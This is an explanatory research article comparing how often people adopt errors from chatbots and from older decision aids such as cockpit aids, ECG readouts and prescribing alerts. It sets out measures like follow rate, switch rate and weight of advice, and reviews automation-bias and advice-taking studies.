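# Do people adopt errors from language models more often than errors from earlier decision aids?

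## What does it mean to adopt an error, and how is it measured?

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation, an estimate or an alert while the person keeps the final decision. Examples include cockpit warning systems, medical expert systems, the alerts that hospital software shows to doctors, and statistical forecasts. Chatbots are the newest kind. They run on language models, which are programs that have learned to write text from large amounts of existing text. All of these aids are sometimes wrong, and people sometimes accept their errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes resulting harms that range from false legal accusations to deaths.

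For decades, researchers measured how often people adopted errors from older decision aids, and since 2023 they have done the same with chatbots. Whether people adopt errors from language models more often depends heavily on how researchers counted adopted errors in each set of experiments.

*Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s by the psychologist Skitka, describes a simulated flight in which undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, the aid gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and the map never did. On average, they obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Students without the aid had no instructions to obey, so there is no comparable figure for them.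 Over all 100 events, students without the aid responded correctly to 84 and students with it to 89.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 238 participants could ask a chatbot about each puzzle. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give the tempting wrong answer about half of the time. Participants consulted it on 53% of the puzzles for which it was set to give the wrong answer, and when they did, they submitted that answer 80% of the time. A separate group without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles.

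The chatbot's 80% and the cockpit aid's 65% have different denominators. The cockpit aid gave its instructions unprompted, so the 65% covers every wrong instruction. The 80% covers only the puzzles on which participants asked the chatbot for an answer, which were 53% of the total. Across all the puzzles, participants asked for and then followed the wrong answer about 42% of the time (80% of 53%). The chatbot's rate is therefore higher than the cockpit aid's by the first measure and lower by the second. Neither comparison is very useful until it is clear what counts as adopting an error and which cases are in the denominator.

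### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in cockpits with electronic displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe cues used this way as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

It takes two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from an aid, and an omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Skitka scored a commission error whenever a student's response matched a wrong instruction, and an omission error only when a student made no response to an event the aid had failed to flag. Pressing the wrong button did not count as an omission, since the student had at least noticed something.

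The comparison with chatbots mostly concerns commission errors, because nearly all of it relies on planted errors, which are wrong answers that experimenters put into an aid's or chatbot's output. A chatbot can also lead people into omission errors, for example by leaving a side effect out of a summary, but a puzzle with one answer can't test for that.

Researchers define adopting an error by how people reach an answer, but they score only the answer. Skitka defines a commission error as following a directive without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it, but the score shows only whether the response matched the directive. A student who never looked at the gauge gets the same score as one who looked at it and believed the aid instead. Shaw and Nave's measure of cognitive surrender, a term they introduce, has the same problem. They define it as adopting an AI answer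 with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning, but they infer it from a match between the participant's answer and the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball problem, reached the wrong answer of ten cents unaided, and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered.

All of these scores measure behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is something a person does, from trust, a state of mind that only partly explains it. People short of time may rely on an aid they don't much trust, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a count of adopted errors.

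### Three research traditions

The cockpit experiment belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Researchers in this field simulate a job with many events, in which the aid performs well on most events but is made to fail on a few. The participants may be professionals or trained students, and they usually have another task to do at the same time. The natural measure is the number of errors participants make per opportunity, meaning per event where the aid fails.

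Psychologists who study advice use a simpler set-up, the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person (the judge) gives an estimate, sees advice and then gives a final estimate. Because the first estimate is recorded, the experimenter can see what the advice changed. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that agreement between a person's final answer and the aid's does not, by itself, show whether the person would have been right or wrong without the aid, or whether the advice had any influence. Of the 22 studies of reliance on AI that they reviewed, 20 used a sequence of steps and four showed the advice together with the task (some did both).

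Two-step experiments, in which people answer before seeing the advice, probably understate how much people adopt when the advice is there from the start. People who have already written down an answer have done the thinking they might have skipped with an aid, and may feel committed to the result.

Chatbot experiments, the most recent tradition, draw on both earlier ones. Researchers typically ask participants a question with a known right answer and plant an error in the chatbot's reply. Some experiments show everyone the reply, while others, like Shaw and Nave's, let participants decide whether to ask the chatbot. The reply is in prose, often with reasons, which makes it harder to score than a response to an alert. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A person can accept the correct part of such an answer and reject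 the rest. Shaw and Nave avoid this problem by using only puzzles with a single numerical answer, which are easy to score but exclude much of what people ask chatbots about.

### The measures and their formulas

Five measures cover nearly everything that the three traditions report.

| Measure | Formula | What the experimenter must record |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation rate | trials on which the person asks the aid ÷ trials on which the person may ask | every request |
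| Follow rate | trials on which the final answer matches the advice ÷ trials with advice seen | final answers |
| Switch rate | people right on their own who change to the aid's wrong answer ÷ people right on their own | an answer before the advice and one after it |
| Accuracy loss | accuracy without the aid − accuracy when the aid is wrong, in percentage points | final answers, and a comparison without the aid |
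| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | two numerical estimates |

Unless the text says otherwise, follow rates here are for wrong advice. An override is a final answer that differs from the advice seen, so the override rate is 100% minus the follow rate.

These numbers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. One hundred people each face one case, and the same aid gives each of them wrong advice.

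| | Right answer | Answer that matches the wrong advice | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| After the advice | 35 | 55 | 10 |

Fifty-five of 100 final answers match the advice, so the follow rate is 55%. Accuracy falls from 60% to 35%, an accuracy loss of 25 points. Of the 60 people who would have been right without the advice, 25 switched to the aid's answer, a switch rate of 42% (25/60). All three figures are accurate, but a reader who saw one in a study of doctors and another in a study of chatbots might think that people in the two studies had behaved quite differently.

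The 42% switch rate assumes that nobody moves from a wrong answer to the right one, and that everybody who gives up a right answer takes the aid's. The other two figures do not need these assumptions. If five people did go from wrong to right, then 30 must have abandoned a right answer for the total to end at 35, and the switch rate would be 30/60, or 50%. Only an experiment that records each person's first answer can distinguish these cases. Shaw and Nave did not record first answers, but compared a group with a chatbot to a group without one. Their design yields a follow rate and an accuracy loss, but the switch rate can only be guessed.

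The follow rate overstates the effect of advice because it includes people who would have made the same mistake without it. Of the 55 matching answers, 25 would have occurred anyway, so the advice added 30. This problem is serious when experimenters plant errors because they are tempting, as Shaw and Nave did. Their chatbot gave the intuitive wrong answer to each puzzle, so some of the people who "followed" it would have given that answer unprompted. If nobody would make the planted error unaided, the follow rate includes only errors caused by the advice, and is probably lower.

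Nor is an override the same as a rescue. In the example 45 people override the aid, and ten of them are still wrong.

When consulting the aid is optional, the accuracy loss also depends on how many people ask. Suppose 200 people face the case and only 100 of them ask the aid. The askers behave as in the table, and the rest work alone and get 60 right. The follow rate is still 55%, since it covers only people who saw the advice. Accuracy over all 200 is 95/200, or 47.5%, so the accuracy loss halves to 12.5 points, even though those who saw the advice followed it just as often. In practice, the askers are unlikely to be a random half. People may well ask when they can't solve the case themselves, and many of them would then have been wrong anyway. Their follow rate would be a poor guide to what would happen if everybody had to look at the advice.

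Weight of advice instead measures how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a person guesses that 200 people attended a concert, sees an estimate of 300 and settles on 250, the weight is (250 − 200)/(300 − 200) = 0.5. Staying at 200 would give 0, and fully adopting the advice would give 1. The weight is negative when somebody moves away from the advice and above 1 when they move past it. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

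The formula does not include the true value. The move to 250 was an improvement if 290 people attended, but it made the estimate worse if 190 did. A high weight of advice is therefore evidence of influence, and it is evidence of adopted error only when the advice was worse than the first guess. Weight of advice also cannot be converted into a follow rate, because an average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moves halfway to the advice or that half of the people adopt it outright and the other half ignore it.

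### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A high follow rate on an aid's wrong answers does not by itself prove that people are credulous. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, a person alone is right in 60, and the person cannot tell the aid's good answers from its bad ones. Someone who follows the aid every time gets 90 answers right and has a follow rate of 100% on the ten wrong ones. A more suspicious person, who tosses a coin each time to choose between the aid and her own judgement, follows fewer of the aid's errors but gets only about 75 answers right.

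The verdict changes once the person can check. Verification cost is the time and effort needed to find out whether the advice is right, and a check is worth making when

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > verification cost.

If an aid errs six times in 100 and checking catches every error, a check is worthwhile when its burden is less than 6% of the harm the error would cause. By this standard, almost any check is worthwhile for a drug dose, but almost none is for a restaurant tip.

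On this view, reliance is reasonable when following the aid is the best policy given what the person knows about the aid, their own ability, and the time and effort needed to check. It is excessive when the aid's record does not warrant it, or when the person skips an available check that is worth the effort. People can also rely too little and lose the benefits of good advice. An intervention that merely makes everybody more suspicious will lower the follow rate, but it will also lead people to reject good advice.

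Researchers define overreliance in different ways. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as relying on a system beyond its warranted capabilities, which fits the account above, but they also report a common definition under which adopting any wrong output counts. Raees and Papangelis favour a strict standard, by which people rely appropriately only if they can tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They argue that somebody who accepts everything from a highly accurate system may do very well but is still merely complying. This standard is a reasonable goal for designers, but it is too strict a test of whether a person behaved sensibly when that person had no way to tell correct advice from incorrect.

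Skitka's students could check the aid against the gauges and the map, which were on the same screen and always right. The students had been told this beforehand, and checking took little more than a glance away from the joystick task. Skitka concludes that the rational response was to go by the instruments, and for those six events that seems correct. The students believed that the aid made mistakes, estimating on average that 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. Over the whole session they still did better than the students who had no aid, and they would have done even better if they had also checked the gauges.

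The chatbot case is less clear. The bat-and-ball puzzle, at least, is easy to check. If the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and together they cost $1.20, so anybody who did that sum would have caught the error. People without the chatbot solved only 46% of the puzzles, and the chatbot was right on about half, so a participant who copied its every answer could expect to do no worse than somebody working alone. Shaw and Nave grant that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best thing to do. Their participants could not know that this chatbot was set to give wrong answers half of the time.

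## How often did people follow wrong advice from decision aids before chatbots?

Studies of older decision aids don't give a single rate to compare with the rate for chatbots. In experiments that counted responses to wrong advice, people accepted between 40% and 87% of it. Some of them would have made the same mistake without an aid, including most of those in the study with the highest rate. On hospital wards, however, doctors are known for dismissing their software's alerts.

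### Instructions in a simulated cockpit

The 65% in Skitka's first experiment is an average over students who behaved very differently. Nearly half (46%) obeyed five or all six of the wrong instructions, about a quarter obeyed two or fewer, and one student obeyed none.

The same aid also gave no prompt for six events that needed a response. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but her average implies 59%.) This comparison is fairer than the one for wrong instructions, because both groups faced the same six events without a prompt. Having an aid made students worse at noticing events for themselves. The aid helped on the other 88 events, for which it gave correct instructions. Students with the aid responded correctly to 94% of them, and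 students without it to 82%.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) appear to describe the same experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. They write that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid missed but not of the session as a whole.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether a colleague would help. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs, with a co-pilot who helped to watch the screen while working through multiplication problems. On average they obeyed 3.25 of six wrong instructions (54%), and the pairs did no better than the students who flew alone. Adding "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students beforehand that they must check each one. A warning that people tend to over-rely on such aids, with an explanation of omission and commission errors, did help. Students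 who heard it obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% for students whose ordinary training told them only that they could check.

That is almost exactly the rate in the first experiment, so a rate of about two-thirds seems stable for this task. But the setup was unusual, because participants had to attend constantly to a joystick, received instructions they hadn't asked for, and were undergraduates earning course credit.

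Accounts of how often professional pilots made these errors conflict. Mosier and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that virtually all the pilots in a simulation shut down an engine because of a false fire message. Goddard, in her doctoral thesis *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), attributes an omission rate of 55% and a commission rate of zero to a 1997 report from Mosier's group. The 1997 report may not have counted the engine fire, but with one account near 100% and the other at zero, I would not give a commission rate for pilots.

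A fire warning is an unusual kind of advice. An airliner can fly on its remaining engine, but a real fire may destroy the aircraft, so a crew can reasonably shut the engine down before investigating.

### Wrong advice on a single case

Wrong advice sways lawyers and doctors even though they usually consider one case at a time, without a manual task to do at the same time. *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) uses a theory of persuasion to explain why people agree with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, when it is wrong. *Whom Do We Trust?* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023) puts the rate of agreement with wrong advice on legal cases at 79%, even though participants also had a correct analysis by an attorney. Someone choosing between the two analyses at random would have sided with the system half the time, so 79% suggests a clear preference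 for the system.

But the 79% is a rough figure at best. Amiot and colleagues do not say whether the participants were lawyers or students, or how many would have reached the wrong conclusion alone. They also summarize the cockpit research loosely, describing a 65% "drop" in accuracy, when 65% in Skitka's report is the share of wrong instructions that students obeyed.

The evidence from medicine is better because several studies recorded how often people made the same error without the advice. Most of these studies concern the electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Many electrocardiograph machines also print a suggested diagnosis, which is sometimes wrong.

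Goddard pooled four studies that compared people given wrong advice with a control group. People given the advice made the corresponding error on 231 of 427 opportunities (54%), and the control groups made it on 172 of 407 (42%). So of about 54 errors in every 100 opportunities, about 42 would have happened without the advice, and the advice accounts for the other 12. Goddard weighted the studies by their precision and estimated that wrong advice multiplied the risk of the error by 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

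Results varied a good deal between studies. In Hillson's study, participants read ten written cases with electrocardiograms, and half the participants also received computer reports. Those given a wrong report repeated its error 87% of the time (55 of 63). Those without a report made the same error 70% of the time (40 of 57), so the tracings were evidently hard to read. In Tsai's study, 30 physicians agreed with wrong computer readings 52% of the time when they saw them and gave the same wrong readings 43% of the time when they did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

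In Southern's study, the computer's errors may also have affected the treatment that doctors in training recommended. They made the computer's error in 40% of readings when they had seen its report and in 26% when they had not. Of the 56 who saw a wrong reading, 17 recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with five of the 49 who did not.

The fourth study, Sowan's, fits less well with the others because its control group had a different document rather than no advice. Nurses looked for mistakes in drug administration, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders. Leaving this study out changes little, since the three electrocardiogram studies together give 54% with wrong advice and 43% without.

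All of these experiments used prepared cases. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, another study found that clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. The acceptance rate is well below the rates in the experiments. Atrial fibrillation leaves visible signs on the tracing, so a false diagnosis of it may be easier to catch than the errors Hillson's participants faced. The study had no control group, but doctors would presumably seldom diagnose atrial fibrillation in these patients unprompted, so the computer probably caused most of these errors.

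Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions from a purported AI program. The first ten suggestions were right and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

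The fall in the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it is measured from their accuracy with right advice rather than with no advice. If they would have classified 55% of the images correctly without advice, for example, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 25 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 35. The follow rate for wrong suggestions was at most about 80% in the inexperienced group and 55% in the very experienced group. The actual rates could be lower, since a radiologist can reject the suggested classification and choose another wrong one.

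The experiment also made wrong suggestions common, at 30% after the first ten. In a large Swedish trial, which Sánchez also describes, radiologists using a real AI system to screen women for breast cancer found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial doesn't show how often radiologists followed wrong advice, because its results don't separate the cases in which the AI was wrong. Still, any false positives from the AI did not lead radiologists to raise more false alarms overall.

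### Right answers changed to wrong ones

A doctor who agrees with a wrong computer reading may have reached the same conclusion before seeing it. Goddard therefore considers the clearest measure of automation bias to be "negative consultations", in which a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the aid. She found four studies that reported them, with rates from 6% to 11%.

These rates are far lower than the 54% in her pooled studies, but they are shares of all cases, including those in which the aid was right and those in which the clinician's first answer was already wrong, so the aid could not have changed it from right to wrong.

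Westbrook's study reports enough to correct for the second problem. Clinicians answered 29% of the questions correctly before using the system and 50% afterwards. In 7% of all cases they changed a right answer to a wrong one, so they lost 24% of the answers they initially had right (7 of every 29). To reach 50%, they must also have corrected 39% of their wrong answers (28 of every 71). Consulting the system was clearly worthwhile overall, but the 7% rate understates how often clinicians who had a right answer abandoned it.

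The 24% covers every consultation, and the clinicians presumably found correct information in many of them. The switch rate would probably be higher if it counted only the cases with wrong information.

The other three studies had similar results. Friedman found that a consultation added the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and removed it in 6%. In Berner's study, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 21 of 272 cases (8%). McKibbon reported the highest rate, 11%, but the physicians in that study looked up answers in electronic resources they chose themselves. Some of their new errors may have come from misreading a correct source rather than following a wrong recommendation.

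All four studies also had clinicians answer before they consulted anything, which probably lowered the rates, as in other two-step experiments.

### Alerts that people obey and alerts that they dismiss

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one harmful medicine. For three patients, the software flagged the harmful medicine. For another three, it missed the harmful medicine and flagged a safe one instead, and for the last three it gave no alerts. The students could look up every medicine in a reliable drug reference inside the system. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check.

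When the software flagged a safe medicine, students left it out in 64% of cases (229 of 356), compared with 7% (24 of 324) when there were no alerts. Unlike the errors in the electrocardiogram studies, this error was rare without alerts, so the alerts caused nearly all of the 64%.

Students also overlooked the harmful medicine more often when the software flagged something else (78% of cases) than when they had no alerts (49%). When the software correctly flagged the harmful medicine, they prescribed it in only 8% of cases.

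So the students obeyed about 92% of the true alerts and 64% of the false ones. They had some ability to tell true alerts from false ones, either because they looked in the drug reference or because they knew the medicine. Obeying was also easy, because the instructions were to leave out any medicine that seemed to be an error, and no real patient would go without treatment if the alert was false.

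Later accounts have misreported this study as well. Nguyen (2024), in *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, gives an error rate of 86.6% with inaccurate decision support and 58.8% with accurate support. In the original study, these percentages are changes in the number of errors compared with no support. Students made 320 prescribing errors of all kinds without support, 597 with incorrect support (86.6% more) and 132 with correct support (58.8% fewer).

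Qualified doctors at work behave very differently from Lyell's students. They override medication alerts so often that reviews of prescribing software treat the override rate as a separate outcome. One example is *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review in the series *Making Healthcare Safer IV*. A doctor who overrides most alerts will follow few of the false ones. This can come from the same kind of shortcut as automation bias, although it looks like the opposite.

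The reason lies in how rare serious prescribing errors are. The share of alerts that are genuine is

(harmful prescriptions × share of them flagged) ÷ (harmful prescriptions × share of them flagged + safe prescriptions × share of them flagged).

In a hypothetical hospital, 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions are harmful. The hospital's software flags nine of the harmful prescriptions and 99 (10%) of the 990 safe ones. Only nine of the 108 alerts, or about 8%, are correct, so a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would be right about 92% of the time.

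If better software halved the hospital's false alarms, genuine alerts would still make up only about 15% of the total. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the software would have to flag fewer than 1% of safe prescriptions.

A doctor in this hospital soon learns that alerts are usually false, and reading each one takes time away from patients. She gets into the habit of dismissing them all, the nine genuine ones along with the 99 false alarms. Lyell's students followed too many false alerts but caught most of the harmful medicines that the software flagged. A doctor who dismisses every alert follows no false ones, but she catches only the harmful medicines she would have noticed anyway.

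The students had little chance to form such a habit because they each saw only about six alerts. Half of those were false, but the researchers had told them the alerts were highly accurate, and six were too few for them to learn otherwise.

Frequent false alarms don't necessarily make people less dependent on an aid in other ways. Goddard cites Dixon's distinction between compliance, which is how people respond when an aid signals that they should act, and reliance, which is how they behave when it signals that all is well. In the invented hospital, the software stays silent on 892 prescriptions, only one of which is harmful, so its silence is far more trustworthy than its alerts. A doctor could sensibly ignore most alerts and still take silence as a sign of safety, and would then miss that one harmful prescription. Counting only overrides would not measure that dependence.

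### What goes with high and low rates

The table shows how often people followed wrong advice and how often they made the same error without it. Three rows have no such comparison because in Skitka's experiments only students with the aid had instructions to obey, and the figures for Dratsch's radiologists compare wrong suggestions with right ones. The last column uses unrounded rates.

| Study | People and task | Accepted the wrong advice | Made the same error without it | Difference in points |
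|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first experiment | students, simulated flight | 65% | no comparison | – |
| Skitka, second experiment | students, simulated flight | 54% | no comparison | – |
| Hillson, in Goddard | readers of electrocardiograms | 87% | 70% | 17 |
| Tsai, in Goddard | physicians, electrocardiograms | 52% | 43% | 8 |
| Southern, in Goddard | doctors in training, electrocardiograms | 40% | 26% | 15 |
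| Lyell and colleagues | medical students, prescribing alerts | 64% | 7% | 57 |
| Dratsch, in Sánchez | radiologists, mammograms | at most 80% (inexperienced) or 55% (very experienced) | no comparison | – |

Hillson's study has the highest rate in the table, but Lyell's has by far the largest difference. The difference depends heavily on whether the aid makes the same mistakes as people. An ambiguous tracing may mislead both the computer and the doctor, so many doctors would reach the wrong reading even without seeing the computer's, and the advice can change fewer decisions. Lyell's students had no reason of their own to reject a safe medicine, so a false alert could change many more.

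An error that people would never make themselves can also be easy to spot. Goddard describes a study by Moberg in which people using software that marks suspicious targets in images did not show automation bias. The software's false targets generally looked different from those that human observers picked out by mistake, so people could disregard them. Lyell's students, by contrast, had to know a medicine or look it up to tell that an alert about it was false.

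However, ease of checking does not by itself explain how often people followed wrong advice, and high rates seem to arise in several ways. Skitka's students needed only to glance at a gauge, yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. They were steering at the time, and the aid told them exactly which response to make. Dratsch's radiologists had no steering task, but they could not look up the right classification, and they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

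How often an aid was wrong does not clearly predict how often people followed its wrong advice. About 6% of the instructions in Skitka's first experiment were wrong, compared with about half of Lyell's alerts, yet people followed the wrong ones at almost the same rate. Goddard complains that the studies she reviewed rarely reported how reliable the aid was, which makes this comparison hard to extend. In a short experiment, people's beliefs about the aid may matter more than its actual accuracy. Doctors on a ward see alerts every day, so the accuracy of those alerts has time to shape their beliefs.

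These comparisons are only suggestive, because the studies differ in their participants, tasks and scoring. Lyell and colleagues varied the task within a single experiment, making some cases longer, with 17 pieces of information instead of six, and interrupting students during others. Students followed 69% of the false alerts in uninterrupted short cases, 60% in interrupted short cases and 64% in long cases. None of these differences was statistically significant, although one would expect both changes to make students follow the alerts more often.

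This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept an aid's errors mainly because they are overloaded or lazy. Alberdi (2009) argued that "complacency" is often the wrong explanation for such errors, and that people are deciding under uncertainty and use the aid differently from case to case, depending on their skill and the aid's design. A student who is unsure about a medicine has a reason to leave it out after seeing a warning, even if the warning turns out to be false.

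## How far do people move towards advice in judge-advisor experiments?

In judge-advisor experiments, people usually give even good advice too little weight, whereas in most of the experiments described so far they followed wrong advice quite readily. Participants typically estimate a number, such as the calories in a food, the date of a historical event or the distance between two cities, according to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025).

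*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. All three figures are above the older rule of thumb of about 30%, which *Paying due heed to others' opinions* (Kausel and Bonaccio, 2019) compares with the benchmark of 50%.

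The benchmark is 50% because two people who are equally good at a task do best, on average, by taking the midpoint of their guesses. If a man weighs 164 pounds and two people guess 150 and 190, their errors are 14 and 26 pounds, but the midpoint, 170, is 6 pounds off. When both guesses are too low or both too high, the errors don't cancel, but the midpoint's error is no larger than the average of the two errors.

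Splitting the difference is no longer best when one of the two is more accurate. If their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

weight on advice = (person's average squared error) ÷ (person's average squared error + advisor's average squared error).

The best weight to give advice is 80% when the advisor's errors are typically half the size of one's own, and 20% when they are typically twice the size. The range that Bailey and colleagues found, from 32% to 48%, is narrow by comparison. People probably move too little towards good advisors and may move too far towards bad ones.

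### Why people stay close to their first answer

Psychologists call the tendency to discount what others tell us egocentric discounting. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and a review by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) as evidence that people routinely do this. There are three main explanations for it.

One explanation for why people underweight advice is that they know the reasons for their own answer but not for the advisor's. A woman guessing a stranger's weight may be thinking of an uncle with the same build, but she sees only a number from the advisor. *Seeking advice* (Hütter and Ache, 2016) builds on this idea and describes underweighting as the result of a biased sample of information.

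Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first answer, adjust it toward the advice, and stop at the first number that seems acceptable, which is usually too early. This could happen even if they don't think their own judgement is better than the adviser's.

The third explanation is overconfidence, meaning that people think they are more accurate than the advisor when they are not.

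One of Logg and colleagues' experiments helps to separate the three. In it, 403 participants learned that they would estimate how a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before making an estimate or seeing any information about the state, they chose whose estimate would decide their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own.

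Overconfidence explains the gap between 88% and 66%. The first two explanations do not, because these participants had no first answer to anchor on and no reasons that applied to the particular state. Participants were more confident in the estimate they were about to make than in another participant's, even though their own estimates could not, on average, be more accurate than other participants'. Most still chose the algorithm because they were even more confident in it.

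Overconfidence does not explain everything either. When Logg and colleagues had people guess a man's weight from a photograph, those who were surer of their first guess moved just as far toward the advice as those who were less sure. Anchoring could explain that result, since everybody had written down a number. But it cannot explain why people in the researchers' other experiments moved further toward the same number when they believed it came from a different advisor.

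### Advice from algorithms and from people

In their first three experiments, Logg and colleagues gave participants identical advice and changed only its label. The advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm that had processed those people's answers. The fifth row of the table comes from a later experiment in which the two labels described advice of different quality.

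| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast the chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how attractive one person will find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the man's weight, students | 154, including a third group that chose its advisor | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Visual estimate, one person's advice or an average of 314 | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

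People gave advice 10 to 16 percentage points more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give the advice labelled as human 14 points more weight. In the experiment with students, 39 of the 52 who could choose their advisor chose the algorithm.

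People can prefer advice from algorithms to advice from other people and still give the algorithms too little weight. In the last experiment in the table, participants knew that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm had used 314 people's estimates. The best weight is about 0.5 for one person's advice and close to 1 for an average of 314 people's estimates. The weight participants gave was therefore too low by about 0.26 for the human advisor and about 0.66 for the algorithm.

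Professionals were an exception to the preference for algorithms. Logg and colleagues gave the photograph task and three forecasts about business and world events to 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 people recruited online. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice. The professionals gave each less than the 30% weight that is usual in this research. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants.

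The professionals could have discounted the advice because they knew more about world events and so had more reasons for their own forecasts, or because they overrated those forecasts. They also discounted advice about the photograph, where they had no special knowledge, which is some evidence for overconfidence or a general habit of not taking advice. The professionals differed from the online participants in other ways too, including age and sex (67 of the 70 professionals were men), so profession may not be the cause.

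In nearly all of these tasks the advice was good. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds and the advice was 163, so participants who gave the advice more weight became more accurate. The experiments show that an algorithm label increases influence, but they provide little evidence about how often people would accept an algorithm's errors. In one forecasting task, the advice happened to be poor. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and one did so in the last days of December. Anyone who lowered their forecast to match the advice therefore became less accurate.

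Logg and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with those of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who introduced the term "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. They were more forgiving of mistakes made by people, including themselves.

Whether participants had seen the algorithm perform explains most of the conflict. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen it perform, either preferred it to human judgement or were indifferent. Logg's participants also had no record of their algorithm's performance. People can favour an algorithm at first and then lose confidence in it after seeing it fail.

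People do not always lose faith in a system after seeing it err. Logg and colleagues cite Dijkstra's 1999 work on expert systems as a case in which people continued to prefer the system's advice.

People also have to find out that an algorithm was wrong before they can lose faith in it. Somebody who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer and never finds out has no reason to trust it less next time.

### Chatbots as advisors

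In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) ran a judge-advisor experiment with 87 students at the University of Osaka. Each student read 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by GPT-2, an early language model, and some by both. For each article, they estimated what percentage a person had written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student, and then gave a final answer.

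Students gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.592 and other students' advice an average weight of 0.326. The weight for students' advice is close to the usual result for human advice, and the weight for ChatGPT's is well above it. Yet the two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate. On a scale where 100% is a perfect estimate, ChatGPT's advice averaged 72.1% and the students' 71.9%, while answering "50" every time would have scored 60.3%. Students who saw ChatGPT's advice improved from 70.3% to 73.4%, and those who saw other students' advice from 71.3% to 72.7%.

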